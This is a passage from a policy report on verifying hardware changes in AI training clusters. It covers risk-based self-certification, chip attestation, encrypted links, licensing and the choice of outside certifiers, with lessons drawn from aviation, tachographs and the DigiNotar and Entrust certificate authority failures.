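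A cluster operator could copy this method with firmware that reports accurately during a scheduled check and behaves differently afterwards. It could also disconnect undeclared links before an inspector arrives. An audit therefore adds little to the operator's word if the operator knows when it will happen and what it will measure.

### How far the comparison goes

Investigators wrote about Boeing and Volkswagen because certification had failed, so the two cases cannot show how often it fails. Aviation's wider record is much better. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* cites FAA figures showing that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Manufacturers did much of the certification work during that time. Extensive delegation can therefore coexist with a very good safety record, but the figure does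 not prove that delegation makes flying safer, because better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the decline.

Aircraft makers have an incentive to be careful because they suffer when their products fail in public, as Boeing did after the crashes. A cluster operator may lack that incentive. If it hides extra chips, it gets the computing power it wanted, and any harm may fall on people far away. The success of delegation in aviation is therefore weak evidence that operators would report honestly when a limit constrains them.

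A false certification would probably also be harder to discover than it is with cars. Crashes are hard to miss, and anyone can buy a car and drive it with measuring equipment on board. A university cannot enter a private data centre to count the chips, and customers who rent part of a cluster can test only the chips assigned to them.

In other respects, hardware changes are easier to certify than aircraft. An inspector can check whether chip B now occupies slot 4 by looking in the slot, whereas deciding whether flight software is safe takes expert judgement about rare events. Physical inspection and evidence from the cluster's behaviour can also make false statements more likely to be detected, without requiring another statement from the operator.

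### Sorting changes by risk

A regulator can begin by asking how much an operator would gain from falsely certifying a class of change, whether once or many times. If the gain would be close to nothing in both cases, the operator can certify those changes itself.

For valuable changes, self-certification with unannounced audits should be sufficient if someone could discover a lie without the operator's help and early enough to undo the result, and if the probability of detection meets the deterrence condition. Otherwise, the operator should need outside approval before it makes the change.

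Penalties affect which classes can safely stay with the operator. Suppose that a missing chip is worth $30,000, and that an operator caught falsely certifying it loses that gain and pays a $1 million fine. Cheating on one chip becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection reaches about 3%. For 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian smuggling case, the gain would be $72 million. If the regulator still imposed only one $1 million fine, it would need an almost 99% chance of detecting the scheme to make it unprofitable. If it fined the operator for each chip, as the European Commission can now do for each car, 3% would still be enough, provided that the operator could pay.

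A reasonable starting point might look like this, with stricter treatment as the operator's willingness to cheat increases:

| Change | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a fan, or a cable between the same two ports | Self-certify | Self-certify | Self-certify with audit |
| Replacing a failed chip with an identical one | Self-certify | Self-certify with audit | Outside approval |
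| Adding chips while far below a limit | Self-certify | Self-certify with audit | Outside approval |
| Adding chips, or installing faster ones, close to a limit | Self-certify with audit | Outside approval | Outside approval |
| Sending chips off site | Self-certify with audit | Outside approval | Outside approval |
| Linking groups of chips that the operator declared separate | Self-certify with audit | Outside approval | Outside approval |
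| Updating firmware that enforces a limit or answers checks | Outside approval | Outside approval | Outside approval |

The regulator, not the operator, should decide which row applies, and should choose the stricter treatment when a case is unclear. Firmware used in the checks needs outside approval in every setting because a bad update could make all later reports unreliable.

Small changes also need a combined limit, because an operator could otherwise expand a cluster through hundreds of additions that each look harmless. If a cluster is 10,000 chips below its limit, for example, the regulator could let the operator certify up to 5,000 added chips between audits and require approval for any more. This would not stop an operator from adding chips without recording them.

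Outside approval can also fail in an openly adversarial setting, because an operator that does not fear discovery can refuse to ask for it. Requiring approval then works only if the new hardware cannot run without it, or if inspectors are present and able to stop the work.

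## Identifying each chip with keys built into the hardware

Anyone can type a serial number into an inventory, even for a chip that does not exist. A key built into the chip is harder to fake, because a working chip has to sign a message with it before the verifier accepts the entry. Such keys can also help enforce a rule that changes need prior approval, if unapproved chips cannot exchange data with the others or stop working without a licence.

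### From a key in the chip to an entry in the inventory

A verifier can build a baseline inventory from these keys by repeating one procedure for every chip:

1. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier obtains this certificate and checks the signatures that link it to the maker's root key, of which the verifier already holds a trusted copy.
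3. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip computes hashes of its firmware, called measurements, puts them in a report with the challenge, and signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of firmware that it accepts.

If every check succeeds, the verifier records the chip's identity, its firmware version and the date.

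The checks catch different kinds of false report. Sokolov (2026) tested them in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. A fresh report with the right measurements passed. When Sokolov altered a measurement, the signature was still valid, but the measurement no longer matched the reference value, so the report failed. An old report sent in response to a new challenge also failed because it contained the wrong random number. The experiment shows that the protocol can work, but it did not test how well a physical chip protects its key.

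### Nvidia's certificates and measurements

Nvidia's H100 follows this procedure with some additions. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. The reports are part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the company running the machine.

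During production, Nvidia burns a Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset afterwards. The chip doesn't sign reports with this key directly. It mixes the fused secret with measurements of its early firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses that. Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Purpose | Where the verifier gets it |
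|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Holds the public key for checking reports; the Device Identity Key signs it | The GPU |
| Device Identity | Identifies one particular chip as a genuine Nvidia product | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Holds the key for checking the Device Identity Certificate | Nvidia's driver software |
| Model | Links the Provisioner Certificate to the root | Nvidia's driver software |
| Root | Nvidia's own certificate, where the chain ends | The verifier's own copy |

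The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it because someone who tampered with the driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The verifier also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each gives the type of measurement, its size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download signed files of reference measurements from Nvidia, checks the files' certificates, and compares the records with the reference measurements. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match an allowed value.

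A legitimate update to early firmware can change the attestation key, so an inventory should identify each chip by its Device Identity Certificate instead. Nvidia's reference files list all the firmware that Nvidia considers genuine for a given version, which may include versions without the features that a rule on AI training relies on, so a regulator would need its own shorter list.

Nvidia introduced this mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so older chips do not support it. If an operator replaced one of 50 A100s in a cluster with an H100, only the new chip would support the mode.

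### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a device holding a particular key answered the challenge and reported a particular firmware version. If 1,000 chips with different identities all answer, the operator has access to at least 1,000 working chips, but it may also have others that didn't answer, for a total of, say, 1,300.

This minimum is useful for export controls because the operator will not get a reply from chips that have been sold or destroyed. The operator might still get one from a stolen chip if whoever has it cooperates, because the challenge and the reply can travel over the internet. The report contains nothing about which building or slot the chip is in, or which cables are attached to it.

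To enforce a limit on training size, the verifier needs an upper bound on the number of chips the operator has. Valid reports can't provide one, however many there are, because the operator can pass every check by declaring only the chips it wants counted.

A report also describes the chip at only one moment, and the operator could restart it with different firmware an hour later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending challenges at random times, or adding a counter to the chip that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The counter could not go down, so the verifier would see at the next check that unapproved firmware had been running.

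### The completeness problem

O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting, in which an operator provides accurate measurements for some of its equipment and conceals the rest. Better signatures do not solve this problem, because a verifier cannot challenge a chip it does not know exists. It also learns little when a known chip does not respond, since the chip may be broken, switched off or absent.

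Concealed chips can also work alongside declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a cluster that mixes compliant chips with others that lack the checking firmware and could exchange data without logging it. Alternatively, an altered host processor could send a compliant chip instructions that leave no record.

In the same work, Baker and colleagues propose two remedies. Compliant chips could check that the others in their cluster also run the required firmware by requesting a certificate signed by the verifier from each one. Or the "master" processor could keep track of the identities of all the chips in the cluster and include them in its certificates. An unauthorised addition or omission could then become visible.

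Suppose Monday's certificate lists 1,000 chips, including chip A. Tuesday's certificate lists chip B instead of A, plus 30 others that weren't on Monday's, but the operator has reported only the replacement of A. The verifier can spot the discrepancy even if the operator never mentions the other 30 chips. This would fix a weakness of self-certification, which is that an operator can leave a change out of its records without signing a false statement.

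However, the proposal is only one sentence in a footnote, which does not explain how the master processor would find the chips, and nobody appears to have built or tested it. A host processor has information only on its own server, which often holds eight AI chips, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would need lists from about 125 servers. If the operator's management software collects those lists, it can leave one out. Each server could sign its own list, but the verifier would then need to know that there are only 125 servers, which is the same problem as knowing that there are only 1,000 chips.

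The list is also only as reliable as the processor that writes it, so replacing a host processor or updating its firmware would become one of the most sensitive changes in the cluster and would need outside approval. Even a processor that has not been tampered with might miss an undeclared machine that appears on the network as ordinary storage, and it could not detect a second cluster with no connection to the first.

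The maker could supply some of the missing information. Nvidia provides a Device Identity Certificate for every chip of this kind, so it could tell a verifier how many exist. If every chip had to appear in exactly one inventory, an operator's 300 undeclared chips would leave 300 identities unaccounted for. The verifier would know how many chips to look for, but not where they were. This would require cooperation from every maker and reliable records of scrapped chips.

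Missing records from known chips are easier to detect. A chip could count the certificates it issues and store the count in memory the operator cannot alter. If the count is 212 and the operator hands over 211 certificates, one is missing. This method works only for chips the verifier can already query.

### Encrypted links for approved chips

A verifier has less need to find every concealed chip if those chips cannot join the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data an AI chip sends over its links and controlling which chips receive the keys, which would limit how many chips can work together.

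An operator might replace chip A with chip B as follows. Chip B answers a challenge, and an approving body checks B's identity and confirms that the cluster will stay within its limit. The body then signs an approval containing B's public key. Firmware on the other chips sets up encryption keys only with chips that have such an approval, so B can now join the training run. If the operator also plugs in chip C without approval, C cannot decrypt the data it receives.

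If all 1,000 chips shared a single key, retiring A or any other chip would mean giving all the remaining chips a new key, because the retired chip could otherwise still read the traffic. Giving each pair of chips its own key avoids this. There are 499,500 possible pairs, but only those that exchange data directly would need a key. It may be simpler to let each chip's approval expire after a few days, so that A is excluded when nobody renews its approval.

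An approved chip must decrypt data before using it, so encryption does not control what happens to the data afterward. If the firmware allows the chip to pass the decrypted data to the host processor, the operator can forward it to unapproved chips. That route is slower than a direct link, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delays to make it less attractive. But an operator that compromises only a few approved chips could use them to relay data for all the other chips.

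Chips that lack the hardware for encrypted links could instead challenge one another at random intervals. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure. An operator might also change the connections after one challenge and before the next.

### Multi-GPU protection in 2026

In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues could identify encryption hardware on the H100 only for PCIe connections. They expected the much faster NVLink to need its own encryption hardware, which Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, includes.

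Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a server of eight B200s with and without confidential computing. Training was about 10–13% slower with it, and they attribute the whole loss to encrypted communication between GPUs. In a separate test on four GPUs, the operation that training uses to average gradients ran at 156 gigabytes per second instead of 185. (The paper's table lists this as a 10% loss, but the figures imply about 16%.) On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a similar slowdown would be equivalent to losing the output of 10,000 to 13,000 chips, so operators would have a commercial reason to resist a rule requiring encryption. The tests measured only performance within one server, so they don't show whether the protection is secure or how it would work between servers.

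In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) gave two customers separate pairs of the newer B300 GPUs in the same server, and each customer's software could see only its own pair. The server supports 15 possible groups: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two, and eight single GPUs.

Their results also show how easily an operator could change the configuration. The Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the operator's side, controls which GPUs can communicate. Activating or dissolving a group takes 10–20 seconds and requires no recabling. A customer can check each GPU's signed report and the connections visible from its own software, but it cannot verify which version of the Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routes it has programmed into the switches.

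This gap matters more for certifying hardware changes than the slowdown does, because an operator can misdescribe how the eight GPUs in a server are connected even when all eight produce valid reports. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing information and moving the Fabric Manager into a protected environment that can produce its own attestation.

Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields data and code from the rest of the system. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and Nvidia's product page lists the rack as in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises near-native performance. No one appears to have published an independent test of these claims, and the B200 results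 are a reason to measure training performance separately.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | One GPU, or a server's whole set of GPUs if one customer has them all | Gu and colleagues tested one GPU |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in a server | Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s; Yin and Wang ran pairs of B300s |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs in a rack | Nvidia's statements and press reports |

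A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,389 of these racks. Even if each rack could prove its own contents, the verifier would still have to establish how many racks there were and how the operator had linked them.

Nvidia also built this protection to keep a customer's data safe from the operator, but an AI company that trains on its own cluster is both. Gu and colleagues report that the H100 stores the confidential computing setting in memory attached to the GPU, and that a new setting takes effect at the next reset. The operator could therefore switch the protection on for an inspection and off afterwards. A scheme based on encrypted links would need to lock that setting and give an outside body control over which chips receive keys. None of the three generations appears to offer this.

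### Offline licensing

A licence could control whether a chip works at all, regardless of what it is connected to. Under offline licensing, a chip performs a set amount of work and then slows down or stops until the operator loads a new licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into three parts: the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a mechanism that restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but research on licensing AI chips is still at an early stage.

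They summarise a design that Petrie proposed in 2024, in which the licence has four fields:

| Field | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Amount of work allowed | The operator has to apply again when the chip has used its allowance |
| Licence number, which rises with each new licence | The operator cannot load an old licence a second time |
| Device number | The operator cannot use one licence on many chips |
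| Licence provider's signature | The operator cannot write its own licences |

The chip needs matching information, including its device number and the provider's public key, in memory that the operator cannot change. It also has to store the number of the last licence it used, and keep it through a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip could reject any lower number. It should also reject an equal one, or the operator could load the latest licence repeatedly.

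Petrie favours measuring work in clock cycles, which are relatively easy to count and give a fair indication of how many operations a chip has performed. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 9 × 10^14 in a week, so a licence for that number would cover a week of continuous work. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 renewed its licence weekly, the provider would issue about 14,300 licences a day. Software could easily handle that volume, but a person could not review each licence.

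Licensing would help when the operator reports that chip A has failed and the verifier cannot confirm it, because the provider stops renewing A's licence. If the operator lied the day after a weekly renewal, A could do at most six more days of continuous work, wherever it was. Licensing would also help with a chip that the operator never declared, since nobody would issue it a licence.

The allowance measures work, however, and does not expire. An operator could take A out of service with six days of work left and use those six days a year later. Adding an expiry date would require a clock inside the chip that the operator could not reset. Longer licences make this problem worse, while shorter ones increase the risk that a delay at the provider will interrupt an honest operator's training run.

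A licence also does not control how chips are wired together. An operator could use only licensed chips and still join two clusters it had declared separate, so a rule on cluster size would also need encrypted links or inspections. Licensing has no effect on chips made without it, including those already in today's clusters.

A licence provider could shut down a cluster by refusing to renew licences, so it matters a great deal who runs the provider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a less drastic version, in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the requests while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier learns how many chips are in use but cannot veto their work, which also means it cannot stop an unapproved change before it takes effect.

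### Physical possession and trust in the maker

Published research has shown that someone with physical possession of a server can defeat some attestation schemes. This is a particular concern for a cluster inventory, because the party with a reason to cheat may have the hardware in its own building for years.

Chip makers do not necessarily claim to protect against an attacker who owns the hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's system assumes that the attacker may control all the host's software and remove GPUs or move them around, but sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. This is the researchers' account, not a guarantee from Nvidia. Before relying on a chip's reports, a regulator should get a written statement from the maker on whether its security claims cover an attacker who owns the hardware. If they do not, the scheme will need seals or inspections to reveal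 tampering.

If an operator extracted a chip's secret key, another device could impersonate that chip. Each chip has a different key, so one stolen key would compromise only one identity. An operator hiding the sale of 2,400 chips would need 2,400 keys, but one linking two clusters might have to compromise only a few devices. Anyone who stole the maker's signing key could create certificates for chips that do not exist.

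The maker could also misuse its position. Sokolov points out that attestation shifts the need for trust to the hardware maker. Nvidia controls the root certificate, the service that lists revoked certificates and the reference measurements, so a verifier that distrusts Nvidia, or the government with authority over it, has little reason to trust the result. This could rule out the approach for an agreement between the United States and China unless both sides can examine the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, to compare their circuits with the declared design. It also suggests transferring the power to approve firmware from the maker to the verifier.

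Honest chipmakers also make mistakes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies, according to the same work. Firmware updates can fix some such flaws, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts for the life of the chip. The regulator would then have to choose between accepting weaker evidence from every affected chip and requiring operators to replace those chips, possibly millions of them.

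## Choosing and overseeing an outside certifier

Data centre operators already issue digital certificates to their own machines, usually from a certificate authority (CA) they run themselves. These certificates help keep intruders out, but they give a regulator no extra reason to believe the operator. An outside certifier helps only if it checks what it signs and others can find out when it doesn't.

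### Operator-run certificate authorities

Azure Operator Nexus, a Microsoft platform that telecoms companies run on their own sites, is a typical example. According to Microsoft's *Azure Operator Nexus PKI implementation*, each site has its own root CA, which signs its own certificate and never leaves the site. The CA issues certificates for management consoles and internal software. Most last 70 days, and the system renews them about 23 days before they expire. A site can keep working without an internet connection because no outside issuer is involved, and someone who steals one site's root key cannot use it at another.

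The same independence would make the certificates weak evidence for an inventory. If the operator installed 30 undeclared servers, its CA could issue valid certificates to all of them without anyone outside knowing.

*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter design in which an "Owner CA" admits each server to a cluster. A new server has to pass attestation against the CA's expected values before it receives an identity certificate and a secret for deriving further keys. The CA repeats the check periodically and can revoke the certificate. After registration, the CA checks a server's signature directly, without following the certificates back to the chip maker each time. Shang and colleagues see this as an advantage because users depend less on the maker. A regulator may disagree, since the maker's certificates are the part of the evidence that an operator cannot write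 for itself.

The design assumes that attackers may have physical access to the servers but that the Owner CA is trustworthy. An operator that runs this CA could change the expected values or admit a server that fails the check.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) goes further in limiting what the people who run the machines can do. It adds protection to Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers. This protection hides customers' data from the cloud company and from staff with administrative access, and stops them from running unapproved programs. But the chain of trust still starts with the operator, who checks the central certificate service once and signs the first list of permitted software. Asad and colleagues also assume that whoever racks and cables the servers won't attack the hardware. They cite three attacks from 2024 and 2025, BadRAM, Battering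 RAM and TEE.Fail, that work against current designs when the attacker has physical access.

All three systems protect the operator from outsiders, and C8s also protects its customers' data. None protects a regulator from an operator that misstates what its cluster contains, because the operator controls the certificate authority, the list of approved software or the building.

### Checking the facts and signing the result

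Suppose the operator replaces failed chip A with chip B and sends its record of the swap to an outside CA instead of signing it alone. The CA's signature gives the record a reliable date, and the CA can keep a copy that the operator cannot alter. But if the CA has not checked the operator's account, its signature makes a false account look more convincing.

Certification therefore requires someone to examine the hardware or evidence from it, and someone to sign the result. One body can do both, but a scheme should specify the examination in as much detail as the signature. When B replaces A, the scheme might require a fresh response from B, a visit to see B in the slot, and custody of A until an inspector has examined it.

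The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has described how to divide similar work when software checks attestation reports. Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) uses "verifier" for the checking service itself, not for the outside party that wants to know whether the operator is telling the truth. Its roles could carry over to a cluster as follows:

| Role | What it controls | Suitable holder in a cluster scheme |
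|---|---|---|
| Verifier system operator | The computers on which the checking service runs | Anyone except the cluster's operator |
| Verifier service | The software that compares reports with the policy | The outside certifier |
| Verifier tenant | The policy, such as which chips and firmware may pass | The regulator, or the parties to a treaty |
| Attester | The device that produces the report | The operator, since it owns the chips |
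| Relying party | The decision that follows from the result | The regulator or treaty partner |

The consortium allows one organisation to hold several roles, as a cloud company often would. It also expects that the attester and the relying party will typically belong to the same tenant, as a cloud customer might check its own software before giving it a secret. Under a rule on AI training, the attester and the relying party would have opposing interests, so an operator that wrote the policy could approve its own hardware without tampering with the software or the signing key.

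The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that if a cloud company runs the service and acts maliciously, customers may lose their protection against that company. It suggests a separate service, a decentralised one, or continuous monitoring and audits of the company's service. It also requires tamper-evident logs that show who approved each policy change and which policy the service applied to each decision. Without these logs, an operator could loosen the policy for an hour, admit 30 chips and restore the policy undetected.

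### Four possible certifiers

Each likely certifier has access to different facts and has its own reasons to overlook a false one.

| Certifier | Interest | Knowledge | Access | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Wants to keep the operator as a customer and avoid blame for smuggling | Can recognise every chip it made, but knows little about cables or other makers' parts | Mostly remote, unless a contract allows visits | Confirms that a chip is genuine but not where it is |
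| Commercial CA | Earns a fee, often from the operator | Can protect keys and process requests, but may not understand AI hardware | Usually none | Signs what the operator sends, or loses control of its keys |
| National regulator | Wants the rule to work but may favour domestic companies | Knows the rule and the operator's earlier filings, but may lack engineers | Whatever the law grants, possibly including entry without notice | Falls behind, or defers to the operator's experts as the FAA did with Boeing |
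| International body | Wants the agreement to last | Can compare reports from several countries | Only what the member states allow | Cannot enter a site, or cannot get its members to act on a breach |

A chip maker is the best source on whether a chip it made is genuine, but it is a poor choice as the only certifier. A cluster may contain accelerators, host processors and switches from several companies, and a maker that refuses a large customer's request may lose sales to a competitor. A commercial certificate authority can keep a signing key safe for a modest fee, but it would have to hire or appoint people to examine the hardware.

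For a national rule, the regulator is best suited to sign the certification, because it can demand entry and punish false statements. Governments would find it harder to accept each other's regulators under a treaty, because a rival state's regulator might want to conceal the same thing as the companies it certifies. An international body would be a better certifier in that case, provided that the treaty gave it access to the machines.

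These bodies could divide the work. The maker could confirm chip identities, an approved inspection company could check slots and cables, and the regulator or international body could decide whether the change is permitted. A scheme could also require several of them to sign, so that one corrupt certifier could not certify a change alone.

### How Intel approves a replacement processor

Intel runs a service that vets individual processors when the owner of a server adds or replaces one. The service is for SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a feature that protects part of a server's memory from other software. Processors in the same server must share secret "platform keys" so that each can read data the others encrypted. A replacement cannot join until it receives those keys. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) states that whoever certified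 the server must vet a new processor before it receives the existing keys.

Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* describes the procedure:

1. When the server starts, its firmware notices that one processor has no valid copy of the platform keys. It switches SGX off and writes a request containing the new processor's identity.
2. Software on the server sends the request to Intel's registration service.
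3. The service looks for the processor in a database of the certificates that Intel has generated. It checks that Intel has not revoked the certificate and that the processor is consistent with the rest of the server.
4. If the checks succeed, the service signs a "platform membership certificate" containing the processor's public key.
5. The server restarts. Microcode, the lowest-level software in the processors, verifies the membership certificate and uses the public key to check a signature from the new processor. It then gives that processor the platform keys.

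The service doesn't check a signature on the request in step 2, because the firmware that writes it has no access to the processor's private key. Intel's database shows that a processor with this identity exists and is in good standing, and the signature in step 5 shows that the processor with the matching key is in the server. In a cluster scheme, the maker could similarly confirm B's identity from its records, while equipment on site confirms that B is present.

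Operators also have an incentive to seek approval, because the repair will not work without it. An operator that skips approval cannot add the new processor and keep the old keys.

But Intel's service would miss several changes that matter under rules on AI training. When the owner removes a processor, the system treats the next start as normal and sends no request to Intel, so nobody certifies where the processor went. Moving the same processors to different sockets also needs no approval. The owner can avoid the replacement procedure by resetting SGX, which deletes the old keys and creates a new platform identity. A verifier could notice the new identity and ask for an explanation, but the service treats resets as a legitimate way to reuse hardware.

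A server that Intel refuses to register can still run SGX, but it cannot produce the attestation that outsiders accept. This is a serious loss for a cloud company whose customers demand attestation, but not for an operator that trains its own models and would rather not prove anything. For that operator, an approval scheme needs a different consequence, such as exclusion from encrypted links between chips.

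The procedure also needs a response from Intel and an extra restart, and Intel warns that it may not suit sites where servers have no internet access. The registration service learns the server's platform keys. Johnson and colleagues explain that a server can therefore have only one such service at a time, and its owner must delete the keys to change to another. A certifier for AI clusters should not need to hold such secrets, because they would make it a more attractive target for thieves and much harder for a regulator to replace.

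### Tachographs and conflicts of interest

European lorries carry tachographs, which record driving time and speed so that officials can enforce limits on working hours. A transport company may gain from a tachograph that under-reports, much as a cluster operator may gain from an inventory that omits chips. The European Union's Regulation 165/2014, in its consolidated text of December 2024, allows only fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers approved by a member state to install or repair tachographs, so transport companies cannot do this work on their own authority.

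The approved workshop checks that the tachograph works and then seals it. Each seal carries the workshop's mark, which national authorities register with the European Commission, so an inspector can tell who vouched for the installation. A workshop must inspect the tachograph at least every two years for broken seals and devices that manipulate its data.

The tachograph regulation allows a repairer to break a seal during a vehicle repair without waiting for an official, but somebody must record the date, time and reason and keep the statement in the vehicle. An approved workshop must check and recalibrate the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days. A cluster scheme could similarly let an operator make an urgent repair on its own statement, with an outside examination soon afterwards. This would suit changes that an inspector can undo, but not the sale of a chip or a week of prohibited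 training.

The regulation also addresses the certifier's independence. Article 24 requires member states to take appropriate measures to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies, and additional measures where there is a serious risk of one. It doesn't explicitly forbid a transport company from owning a workshop or specify the additional measures, so much depends on national authorities. A rule for AI clusters should be more precise and at least bar a certifier from having the same owner as the operator.

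Authorities audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years, sometimes without a visit. Unannounced technical audits must cover at least 10% of fitters and workshops each year. Authorities must publish the list of approved workshops and withdraw approval from those that fail in their duties. Workshops need an electronic card for this work, and it expires within a year, so even a workshop that does nothing wrong must regularly show that it is competent and reliable.

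A 10% audit rate may be enough for a garage with hundreds of customers and too low for a certifier with three. Suppose that one operator provides a share s of a certifier's income and will leave if the certifier refuses to sign a false record. By signing, the certifier keeps that share. If an audit exposes the false record, the certifier loses its approval and with it the other 1 − s. Putting these amounts into the earlier deterrence condition gives:

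p ≥ s / (s + 1 − s) = s

To deter a certifier from signing false records, the chance of detection must be at least as high as the operator's share of the certifier's income. If audits reach 10% of certifiers and find every false record at those they reach, a certifier can resist an operator that provides 5% of its income. If the operator provides 60%, audits would need to reach 60% of certifiers. Very few companies run the largest AI clusters, so most independent certifiers would depend heavily on one or two of them. A regulator can reduce this pressure by choosing the certifier for each cluster and paying it from a common fund, so that operators cannot dismiss a certifier that refuses to sign.

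Article 12 separates approval of a device's design from approval of each installation. A certification body designated by the Commission examines security, the national authority examines whether the device functions correctly, and a single laboratory under the Commission tests whether it works with other equipment. Before changing the hardware or software, a manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the design. AI clusters could use the same division. A central body would approve each new accelerator model or firmware version once, and local inspectors would check that the installed hardware matches what it approved.

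### DigiNotar and Entrust

The best-documented failures of outside certifiers are those of the certificate authorities (CAs) that web browsers rely on. A browser trusts a website's certificate if any CA it accepts has signed it, so anyone who can misuse one CA can impersonate sites that have no connection with that CA.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, investigates its collapse. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011 and reached the segment with the CA servers on 1 July. The servers stood in a highly secure room and had no direct route to the internet, but the intruder tunnelled through other machines on the company's network. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

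DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a DigiNotar certificate for google.com that the company had never revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The company went bankrupt, and *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises it for failing to report the attack immediately to customers or the authorities.

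Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure that they had found them all. The intruder controlled all eight CA servers and had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out an intrusion. The intruder may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Everyone therefore had to stop relying on everything the affected CAs had issued, including the genuine certificates.

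Keeping signing keys inactive when they are not needed might limit such damage. At DigiNotar, making a certificate required an active signing key in a separate security device, and staff activated the keys with smartcards. The card for a payments CA had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could not have signed anything with that CA's key, even while controlling its server. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the other cards.

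Entrust lost the trust of browser makers in 2024 without suffering a break-in. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates by default, and an update to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) said blocking would start on 12 November. Mozilla announced a similar step for Firefox that summer. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust admits that it misinterpreted the industry's rules on issuing certificates and that its attempted fix produced more incorrect certificates, though it describes these later errors as unrelated to security. In *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024), Sectigo also blames extremely slow revocations, although Sectigo is a competitor that was offering to take over Entrust's customers.

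Entrust's mistakes came to light partly because certificate authorities (CAs) have to disclose their own failures. Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store will Affect the Internet* quotes Google's requirement that CAs report incidents on a public website, whatever they think the impact is. Other specialists can then ask questions and compare the answers with what the CA does next. A cluster certifier should have a similar duty, with a delay or redactions where publication would reveal a security weakness.

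Google could act against Entrust because it decides which certificate authorities Chrome accepts, and because Entrust's customers could, as Google told website owners, get new certificates from many other authorities. If only one certifier could approve changes to AI clusters, a regulator would probably hesitate to remove it, because doing so would halt every repair. At least two approved certifiers should be ready to take over each other's work.

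Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that a user or company can override Chrome's decision to distrust Entrust certificates by explicitly trusting them on its own computers. That is reasonable for a company managing its own browsers, but an operator with the same power over the chips in its cluster could reinstate a certifier that the regulator had rejected.

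### Revoking a certificate or a certifier

A certificate authority (CA) revokes a certificate by announcing, before it expires, that others should no longer rely on it. The CA can publish a signed list of revoked serial numbers, or run a server that reports whether an individual certificate has been revoked. Both methods depend on the CA knowing what to revoke. The google.com certificate stayed valid after DigiNotar's first clean-up because DigiNotar did not know it needed revoking.

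Short-lived certificates reduce that dependence. In C8s, a program must produce a new attestation report to renew its certificate. If its software is no longer on the approved list, renewal fails and the program loses its connection to other programs when the old certificate expires. Asad and colleagues therefore use no separate revocation system. A rejected chip can stay connected for up to a week with a seven-day certificate, and up to ten weeks with a 70-day one. But if the certificate service fails for longer than the certificates last, machines running approved software are disconnected too.

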